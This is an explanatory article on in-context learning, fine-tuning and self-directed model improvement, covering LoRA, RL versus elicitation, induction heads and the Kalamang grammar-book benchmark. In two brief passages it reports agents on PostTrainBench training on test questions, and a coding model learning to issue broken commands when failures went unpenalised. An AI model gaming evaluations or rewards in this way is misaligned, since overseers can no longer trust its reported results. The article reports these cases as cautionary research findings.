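# In-context learning and self-directed fine-tuning: how language models could improve their own capabilities

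## What a language model can change about itself

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions, write working code or reason through mathematics. A base model that has learned to follow instructions is called an instruction-tuned model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Researchers have begun to ask how much of that later work a model could do itself.

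After its developers have finished building it, a language model can still get better at a task in two ways. Useful information can be added to the text it reads, or its weights can change.

### Weights, tokens and context

Those numbers are the model's weights. There are billions of them, and they set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. As the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, they begin as random values, and training adjusts them little by little until the model behaves usefully. What a model learns is spread across its weights, not stored in a list of facts that someone could open and correct.

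Before a model reads text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few digits. Many tokenizers split dates badly. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 20250312, which becomes 202, 503 and 12, so the middle piece mixes the end of the year with the month. The tokenizer for Alibaba's Qwen models splits dates into single digits.

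The context is all the text a model can read at one time, including instructions, examples, the conversation so far and its own notes. Developers measure its size in tokens. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could hold 2,048 tokens. Google's later Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million, or some 25 novels by Transformer's count.

A model in use normally ends each session with the same weights it began with. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, people use the same model that evaluators tested. Freezing also protects the model from its users, who could easily corrupt it if it updated after every conversation. A chatbot can greet a returning user by name without any change to its weights, because software saved the name in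 a separate database and put it back into the context.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, uses people's reactions to its coding model to train the model, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. But the company runs this process, and its engineers built the pipeline that gathers the data, computes the update and tests the result before release.

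### One date format, learned twice

A freight company might write its dates as year, day, month, so that 14 March 2025 becomes 20251403. A model might work out that date unaided, because there is no fourteenth month. But a model used to the order year, month, day will probably read 20250403 as 3 April, when the company means 4 March.

An employee can paste the rule and five examples into the prompt. If the model then reads the company's dates correctly, it has used in-context learning, which means doing a task better because of information in the context, with no change to the weights. The only change is in the model's temporary working state, which consists of the intermediate results it computes from the text in its context. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that systems typically discard this state after a task. In the next session,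 the model will read 20250403 as 3 April again.

The company can get around this by saving the note and having software insert it every time. Many current systems work this way. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and its harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to run in. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around them. A lasting change can go into either. The agents in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) never change their weights and store everything they learn in the harness. But the model still has to read the saved note each time, and the note takes up room in the context.

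The other route is fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. The company collects a few thousand of its documents and trains the model on them. The model can then read 20250403 as 4 March without an explanation in the prompt, in every session and for everyone who uses that version. It may also do so for a customer who meant 3 April. Training on something new can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. The change is also harder to undo than a note, which anyone can delete, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, nobody knows how to reliably remove a single habit from the weights. The practical remedy is to keep the old version and go back to it.

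Changing the prompt is quick, takes little compute and is easy to reverse, while the effects of fine-tuning last. *Learning, Fast and Slow* argues that in-context learning by itself typically can't match the gains available from updating the weights. A method called self-distillation tries to combine the two by training a model to do without some text in its context what it already does with that text there.

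### How GPT-3 made the prompt a place to learn

Before 2020 the standard way to get a language model to do a new task was to fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the model's weights fixed. They gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples, as many as fitted in its context. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only the instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with the full set. The last score equalled or beat those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. The method failed on some other tasks, such as ANLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, where GPT-3 did little better than chance.

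Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples or only used them to recognise a task from its training, and researchers have continued to ask this question. They thought the answer varied by task. In their view, the ability to translate must come from pre-training, while using invented words looked more like learning something new. Given a definition of the made-up verb "screeg", GPT-3 produced a usable sentence with the past tense "screeghed".

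### What it takes to change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs example answers. For each question x with example answer y, training lowers −log p(y|x), which raises the probability p that the model gives that answer. The examples can come from people, from a stronger model, or from the model being trained, with a filter to remove the bad ones. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the limits of SFT come mostly from what the examples contain.

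Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a reward instead. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics the score is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each score with the others in the group. If three of eight attempts read a freight date correctly, those three become more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight fail, the scores are equal and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. A verifier is a program or rule that checks whether an answer is right without a human. A verifier for dates takes a few lines of code, but nobody has one as dependable for the quality of an essay.

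LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning and works with either kind of training. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers. LoRA freezes a grid of k by n numbers and trains two thinner ones, k by r and r by n, whose product is added to the original. With k and n at 4,096 and r at 16, the thin grids hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the frozen one. Ordinary fine-tuning uses some 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software must store running values for the update as well as the weight itself. By the formula in *LoRAFusion* (2025), LoRA needs a little over 2 bytes per weight in this example. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut total GPU memory for GPT-3 by a factor of three. Removing the added weights restores the original model. The publication *Transformer* compares these weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which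 are good for amendments but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

### Three senses of "self"

In self-directed fine-tuning, a model chooses the data, method or settings. People describe quite different arrangements as a model improving "itself".

Strictly speaking, a language model changes itself when it changes its own weights. It writes or picks the training material, software carries out the update, and the updated model chooses the material for the next round. Gains can compound this way, but so can damage, because a bad round weakens the model that makes the next choice.

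A model may instead train a copy of itself. The copy starts with identical weights, but the original stays unchanged and keeps making the choices, and a failed copy can be discarded. If the copy later replaces the original, this becomes self-modification in the strict sense.

A language model may also train a different model, usually a much smaller one. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, ten hours on one H100 graphics chip to improve a small base model such as Qwen3-4B, while the agent's own weights stay the same.

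Most of the evidence on models that plan and run a training job comes from cases where they train another model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems, including DataMaster, AutoTrainess and ANDES, that try to make agents better at PostTrainBench. Cost is probably a large part of why researchers study this case. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that measuring a single proposal for improving a model takes a full training run, and researchers can afford many such runs when the models are small. Success at these tasks is evidence that an agent is skilled at training models, but to apply that skill to itself, it would also need access to its own weights and far more hardware.

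### New ability, or an old one made visible

Suppose the freight company's fine-tuned model now reads 90% of the dates correctly, up from 40%. It may have gained a new ability, or it may already have been able to read such dates and only learned to finish its answers in the form the grading program accepts. The second kind of gain, in which training brings out an ability the model already had, is called elicitation. This matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) stresses, because a hidden ability was already present when they tested the model.

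Li and Liu show how large a gain from elicitation can look. When training holds a model close to its starting point, the ideal result of RL is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward, and β sets how tightly training ties the model to its old behaviour. Put the reward at 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β at 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, about 148. A model that was right once in a hundred attempts is now right about sixty times, and yet it could produce the answer before. If p₀ is zero, the result stays at zero. Real models give almost no answer a probability of exactly zero, so Li and Liu ask instead whether the model could produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

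One way to test this is to let the original model try many times. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports such a test and concludes that every line of reasoning in the RL-trained models was already present in the base models, which could even solve some problems that the trained ones no longer could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is in part a reply. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a base model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and only then applies RL. This raised the success rate both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts, so RL could take the model past its original limit, but with outside help.

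We can't settle any of this by testing a model on problems it has already seen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward was random. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figure was zero. The MATH-500 problems had evidently leaked into its pre-training data. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which random rewards brought no reliable gain and only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

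A held-out test is therefore needed, made of problems kept out of both training and the feedback that the model or agent sees. With feedback from the test, an agent can check its score after every attempt and keep the version that scored best by luck. Some agents in PostTrainBench went further and trained on the test questions.

A held-out test still doesn't rule out elicitation. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a Qwen model trained with faulty rewards improved slightly even on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to lay out its answers better.

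### Five questions for any claim of self-improvement

1. What did the model learn? It may be a skill, a set of facts, an answer format, or readier use of something it could already do.
2. Who chose the data and the update? At the freight company a person chose both, so the fine-tuning was not self-directed at all.
3. What signal told good changes from bad? Cursor's engineers at first threw out cases in which their model issued an invalid command. Training then pushed the model towards issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because no penalty followed.
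4. Did the gain last? It might vanish with the session, survive in a saved note or stay in the weights, and a later round of training might erase it or other abilities along with it.
5. What did it cost? The bill includes computing time, human-written data and all the attempts that came to nothing.

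## How a small transformer learns a rule from its prompt

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt or only recognised a task from its training. GPT-3's training text is too large for anyone to list all the tasks in it. Researchers have therefore studied much smaller models and controlled everything that went into their training. Like GPT-3 and most language models since, these models are transformers, a type of neural network, but they read numbers instead of words.

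### Fitting a line without changing a weight

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) built every prompt from a hidden rule. If the rule is "multiply by 2", the prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. A model that has worked out the rule will answer 6. In the experiments, each input x was a list of 20 random numbers, and the rule was another such list, w, which never appeared in the prompt. The output was w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, a linear function of x.

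Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch, without any text. At each of 500,000 training steps, they gave the model 64 new prompts, each with its own w, and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Training covered 32 million rules in total. They then kept the weights fixed and tested the model on new rules.

The benchmark was least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Twenty noise-free examples give twenty equations for twenty unknowns, so least squares finds w exactly and its error drops to zero. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

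Memorizing the training rules can't explain this result. Garg and colleagues calculated that a model using the best-fitting of its 32 million training rules would have an error of about 0.2. They also trained a version on only 10,000 different rules. The best match among those would leave an error of about 0.5, yet this version did nearly as well as the original. The model had learned a procedure for fitting linear functions.

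The researchers trained other transformers on harder kinds of rules. For small decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no branches, the transformer had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a popular program for learning such trees. But the transformer had trained on millions of trees of exactly this kind, where every branch depends only on whether a number is positive. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the numbers, its error fell to 0.31.

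### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

Transformers move information between tokens through attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies that list by trained weights to make three new lists, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the layer compares the token's query with the key of every token available to it, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high total means a good match. Ordinary transformers then apply a softmax function, which turns the totals into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results, and adds that sum to the token. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and multiplies the values by the raw totals.

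Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a single linear attention layer can do one step of gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. Gradient descent starts from a guess, measures how the error changes as the guess changes, and moves the guess a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, and predict the output as w × x, with w starting at 0. The error to reduce is

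L(w) = ½ [(w×1 − 2)² + (w×2 − 4)²]

At w = 0, the slope of the loss is 1×(0 − 2) + 2×(0 − 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 1, so the prediction for the input 3 is 3.

An attention layer can get the same number without ever working out w. Let each input be a key, each output a value, and the new input 3 the query. The attention sum is then

0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

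Both calculations add up the same products in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a weight and then applies it to the query, while attention compares the query with each example first. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples, so in their notation the step size here would be 0.2.)

A second layer can take a second step because the first layer also updates the example tokens. It subtracts the predictions of w = 1 from the outputs 2 and 4, leaving 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5, and the prediction becomes 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining gap to 6, so the next prediction is 5.25.

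This proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions with 10 inputs and 10 examples. Its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, once they corrected for a scaling factor that doesn't affect the output. Even on inputs larger than any in training, its predictions stayed close to those of gradient descent.

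Models with more layers don't follow plain gradient descent as closely. Garg and colleagues' transformer easily beat a simple method that averages the products of inputs and outputs and multiplies the result by the query, which amounts to a single step from zero. Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper models also outperformed as many plain steps as they had layers. They behaved like a faster variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer to correct for curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature directly. In the example above, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, and dividing the slope of 10 by 5 gives w = 2 in a single step.

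There is strong evidence that these models fit a function to their examples, but the exact method probably depends on the architecture. With softmax attention, the match to gradient descent was good but looser. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify inputs by kernel gradient descent, a form of gradient descent that can handle curved boundaries between classes.

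The hand-built layer also depends on having each input and its output packed into one token, whereas in ordinary text they would be separate. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. The model seems to have used its first layer to copy each output into the token of its input.

### How a model continues a repeated sequence

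Researchers at Anthropic had already found a similar kind of copying in models trained on text. An attention layer usually contains several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two heads in different layers that together continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and each word is one token.

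1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The word "sat" now carries a trace of "cat".
2. In a later layer, the second "cat" produces a query that matches any token carrying a trace of "cat". The best match is "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" towards the output, which makes "sat" the more likely next word.
4. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely, and so on through "the mat".

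The later head is called an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. A model with a single attention layer can't carry out this two-step process, because the second step needs the result of the first.

Repeating a sentence is a simple form of learning from a prompt, but Olsson and colleagues suggest that looser versions of the same mechanism, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones, could account for most in-context learning in large models. They tracked 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved sharply early in training, in the same short period when induction heads formed. When they changed the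 architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues presented the general claim as a hypothesis.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the disabling test on larger language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, using sequences of tokens that followed an artificial pattern. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The models evidently needed induction heads for this task, but one would expect such heads to be good at predicting patterned sequences.

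Induction heads also form during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

### Recognising a task from training

A model could also use the examples in its prompt to identify a task it already learned in training. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 completes with "Polish". GPT-3 must have learned Curie's nationality in training. The examples only had to show that the prompt was about nationalities rather than, say, occupations.

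Xie and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which shapes what comes next. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept as it reads. Given a prompt, its prediction is in effect an average over concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

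The freight dates from the first section can be explained this way. Suppose training leads a model to give the order year, month, day a probability of 95% and the order year, day, month 5%. The prompt contains an example in which 20250403 means 4 March. Suppose also that such an example would appear 90% of the time under the second order and, through mistakes, 1% of the time under the first. After one example, the odds in favour of the second order are 5 × 0.9 to 95 × 0.01, so its probability is about 83%. After two examples, it is above 99%. The model hasn't learned a new date format, because it already knew both from training.

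Xie and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the wrong concepts lose their influence as examples accumulate, provided the right concept is distinct enough from the others. This holds even though a prompt made of unrelated examples looks unlike a training document. They also trained networks on an artificial dataset with hidden concepts of this kind. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that doesn't rely on attention, could then learn from prompts. When the researchers removed the hidden concepts from the data, this ability disappeared or weakened, which suggests that the structure of the training text matters a great deal, whatever mechanism a network uses.

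The Bayesian theory assumes that the concept behind the prompt was among those in training, so it doesn't predict what happens with a new one. Bayesian inference also may not describe real language models exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they lack a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information.

### When a model goes beyond its training tasks

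Researchers can use linear functions to test whether a transformer is recognising a rule it saw in training or learning a new one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the number of rules a transformer saw in training, then checked whether it could handle rules it had not seen. Each rule had 8 numbers, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the outputs contained random noise.

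The study compared the transformer with two ideal methods. The first averages the training rules, giving the most weight to those that best fit the examples. No method does better on prompts drawn from those rules. The second is ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours smaller coefficients, which makes it less sensitive to noise. It is the best method when the rule can be any list of 8 numbers drawn at random from the same distribution as the training rules.

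With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the method that uses only those rules, and it did badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same rules also brought the model closer to ridge regression, even on rules it had never seen, but only when the number of rules was above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Below that threshold, the extra training made the model rely more on the rules it was trained on.

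This is surprising, because the model could have lowered its training error by using only the rules it was trained on. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours the general solution. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. In small models, adding layers raised the threshold, perhaps because a bigger model can store the individual rules more easily. The threshold roughly doubled each time the rules doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. The range of possible rules grows far faster than that, so the model can't have succeeded by seeing a rule close to each of them in training.

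Below the threshold, enlarging a dataset without adding variety makes a model worse at new tasks. A person or model assembling training data would need to account for this.

The new tasks were new only in a narrow sense, since they were all linear functions drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks and presented in the same prompt format. Ridge regression is a Bayesian method whose prior covers all those functions, so the experiment counts against a Bayesian account limited to the training tasks, not against Bayesian inference in general. Nobody has a good way to count the tasks in a large collection of text, so it is hard to say where GPT-3 or a newer model would fall. Researchers have since tested models on a whole language taught by a grammar book in the prompt, which is much closer to a new task in the everyday sense.

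### Whether large language models do the same

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the small models show what a transformer can do, not what a language model actually does. The small models were trained only on prompts full of example pairs, whereas language models develop in-context learning as a by-product of training on ordinary text, which contains few such sequences.

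Shen and colleagues also looked inside LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction requires more than 99.99% of the numbers in the grids that produce queries and keys to be zero, but in LLaMA far fewer are. The construction also requires one number to change with how many examples the prompt contains, and it isn't clear how this could happen in a model with fixed weights.

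Their most direct argument is about the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order because it adds up the examples' gradients, but LLaMA's predictions changed noticeably when the researchers rearranged eight examples in its prompt. Versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time do depend on order, but less than LLaMA's in-context learning did.

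Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA on the same few examples they had put in its prompt. The two methods shifted its predictions in different ways, and prompting usually worked better. On AG News, where the task is to name a news story's topic, fine-tuning on 8 examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. They think a model may use the examples to recognise the task and then rely on what it already knew, much as Xie and colleagues proposed.

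These results rule out a simple equivalence between in-context learning and fine-tuning a whole language model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' narrower idea that the transformer adjusts a small model hidden inside its own calculations. Shen and colleagues tested only two guesses about where such an inner model might be, because searching every possible place would take too much computing. They do not propose a mechanism of their own.

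Later work has approached the problem from another direction. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding text to the context has the same effect on an output as a particular change to the weights. Suppose an attention layer passes a single number to the next part of the network, which multiplies it by a weight of 2. Without the context the number is 3, and with the context it is 4, so the output is 8. You could also get 8 without the context, by changing the weight from 2 to 8/3. With lists of numbers instead of single ones, the smallest change to the weights W that does this is

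ΔW = W(b − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here a is the attention layer's output without the context, b is its output with the context, and ‖a‖² is the sum of a's squared entries. The result is a matrix that is the product of one column and one row, the same form as a LoRA update with r = 1.

The model never actually makes this change to its weights. The formula holds for any text and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained network, so it isn't evidence by itself that the model has learned anything useful. Dherin and colleagues add that the successive changes, one for each new token, take the form of gradient descent, but note that this follows from algebra and would be true of any series of changes.

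In their experiments with a transformer trained on linear functions, the implied weight changes reduced the error about as fast as real fine-tuning on the same examples, and were in a similar direction. All the tests used linear functions, so it is still unknown whether this holds for language models.

The equivalent weight change also differs for every query, so usually no single update can replace a prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues looked for an approximate replacement by fitting one fixed change to as many as 100 queries. In a one-layer model, that change worked fairly well on queries they had left out. A method like this could one day turn a prompt into a lasting weight change, which developers now make by training. Later experiments showed that teaching models the same facts by prompt and by fine-tuning can lead to different abilities.

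### Who sets the learning procedure

None of the small transformers had any control over its own learning. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, people picked the type of function, generated the examples and decided that training should reduce the squared error. The trained model's only information about the rule came from the outputs in the prompt, and it got no feedback on its answers. What it inferred about one rule did not carry over to the next prompt. Each answer took a single pass through the network, which needs very little computation, but only because the model had already been trained for 500,000 steps.

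Those steps produced the learning procedure, and examples in a prompt don't change it. If the inputs in the worked example are three times as large, but the rule is still "multiply by 2" and the step size is still 0.1, the pairs become (3, 6) and (6, 12). The first step then takes w from 0 to 0.1 × (3×6 + 6×12) = 9, far past the correct value of 2, and the second takes it to −22.5. A smaller step size would solve the problem, but the step size is fixed in the layer's weights. Von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer got worse on larger inputs in the same way as gradient descent with a fixed step. Garg and colleagues' model, which may use a different method, had an error of 0.58 after 40 examples when they tripled its inputs, compared with 0.0006 at the usual size.

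A language model can adapt more than the single attention layer can, because its prompt can describe a method as well as give examples. The freight company could tell a model to check each date against the rule before answering, and the model might then make fewer mistakes. How well it follows that instruction again depends on its weights. The single attention layer can't take instructions, so anyone who wants it to handle larger inputs has to retrain it on prompts that contain larger inputs.

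## Learning a language from a grammar book in the prompt

The small transformers could learn a new rule from a prompt, but only if they had trained on rules of the same kind. Learning a whole language is a harder test, provided the model hasn't already learned it in training. Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The linguist Eline Visser has written a 500-page grammar of it.

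*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test based on that grammar, usually called MTOB, for Machine Translation from One Book. A model has to translate sentences between Kalamang and English using the book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Few models at the time could hold the whole book in their context, so the researchers also prepared shorter versions, which *Cartridges* (2025) describes. One, of about 100,000 tokens, contains the chapters they thought most important for translation. Another, of about 50,000 tokens, contains an overview chapter, the word list and a table of morphemes, the smallest parts of words that carry meaning.

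Translations were scored with chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shares with a correct one. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 when translating into English and 57.0 into Kalamang. The best language model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang.

In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could read the entire book at once, translated English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. But *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that Google had asked that same learner, who wasn't fluent, to rate both the model's translations and their own. The learner could also have picked up some Kalamang from the test sentences while translating them. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy. The comparison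 with a human is therefore shaky, though the models had clearly learned something from the prompt.

### Examples or explanations

A grammar book explains how a language works and includes many translated examples. In one of Visser's examples, the Kalamang for "The dog ate the fish, after he ate" begins *bal se sor=at*. Labels under the sentence show that *bal* means dog, *sor* means fish and the ending *=at* marks the object. A model might learn about that ending from the chapter that explains it, or it might just reuse *sor=at* from an example. Tanzer and colleagues' test couldn't distinguish between these possibilities because the prompt contained both the explanations and the examples.

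Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated sentences and word pairs, about 18,000 words, from its explanations, about 81,000 words. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper version of Google's model, and tested it on all 100 sentences in both directions. They scored the translations with chrF++, a version of the score that also takes word order into account.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
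|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. Translation in both directions was also better with a word list of about 9,000 words than with the 81,000 words of explanations.

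When the model translated into Kalamang, the whole book did score 3.6 points higher than the example sentences alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the explanations mention Kalamang words that the examples lack. They could predict a prompt's score quite well from the share of the test's words it contained. They compared only a few prompts, so this isn't conclusive by itself. But when they laid out the example sentences neatly with their labels, the score rose to 33.7, only 0.7 points below the whole book.

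The same thing happened with Nepali and Guarani, which the models had probably seen a little of in training. Gemini scored 26.6 in translating English into Guarani with no help. A Guarani grammar lowered the score to 22.2, while the examples from the grammar lowered it only to 25.8.

*Back to School* (2024) reports more mixed results from separate tests. Adding a grammar to a prompt that already had a word list and sentence pairs lowered the score for translating English to Kalamang from 13.2 to 12.2, but raised the score for Kalamang to English from 4.4 to 13.9. That large gain may have come from the thousand or more translated examples in the grammar.

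Aycock and colleagues found some use for grammatical information. They replaced the explanations with a list of the language's features, such as its word-order rules, from a database that linguists maintain. The list was also long, at about 68,000 words. With this list and the examples, Gemini became slightly better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. It also labelled 46.1% of morphemes correctly, compared with 45.4% from the examples alone and 40.1% from the whole book. The differences are small, but they suggest that the book's form was part of the problem. Visser wrote it to describe the language to other linguists, not to teach it.

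They also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, for an hour on one graphics chip, using only the book's example sentences. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but 28.6 translating from Kalamang, well behind Gemini. Fine-tuning Gemini itself on those sentences worked worse than putting them in its prompt. Aycock and colleagues suspect this was because Google had already trained it so heavily to follow instructions.

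Part of the original claim still holds. A language model that knows no Kalamang can learn to translate it to some extent from its prompt. It seems to learn mostly words and phrases, and there is no good evidence that the models in these tests learned to translate by studying the grammar. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of explanations. People chose all the material, the models got no feedback on their translations, and the knowledge lasted only as long as the text stayed in the prompt. Researchers still use the test to study how to make such knowledge last. *SIEVE* (2026), for instance, uses the 50,000-token version to test a way of moving knowledge from a text into a model's weights.

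### From a few examples to thousands

If most of the book's benefit comes from its translated examples, adding more examples should help. Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini about 1,200 sentence pairs from the book, then added 400 from the test's training set. The added pairs raised the score for translating into Kalamang from 26.6 to 40.7, and into English from 33.1 to 46.6. They probably helped so much because they were more like the test sentences than the book's pairs were.

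Choosing the right examples can matter more than having many. For each word in the sentence to be translated, the researchers picked the five book examples that matched it best. Translations into Kalamang using these short prompts, which averaged about 800 words, scored 38.9, far better than translations using all 1,200 examples. The two approaches did equally well for translation into English.

A context of a million tokens can hold thousands of examples, far more than GPT-3's could. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied these much longer lists in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. They found gains on many kinds of task, with up to thousands of examples according to *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025). With enough examples, a model could overcome habits from its pre-training that a handful of examples couldn't change.

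Where the gains flatten depends on the task. When Agarwal and colleagues had a model summarise news articles, the summaries improved up to about 50 examples and then got worse, and some contained made-up dates. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes tasks where a model mainly needs to find the most similar examples from tasks where it has to learn from all of them. Translating Kalamang looks like the first kind, given how well the matched examples worked. For such tasks, a longer list helps mainly by making it more likely that the prompt contains a good match.

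Having people write all these examples is expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues also had the model write them. The model attempted problems with known answers, and the researchers put the solutions that reached the right answer in the prompt. In another version, the prompt contained a long list of problems without solutions. Both methods worked well, particularly on difficult reasoning tasks.

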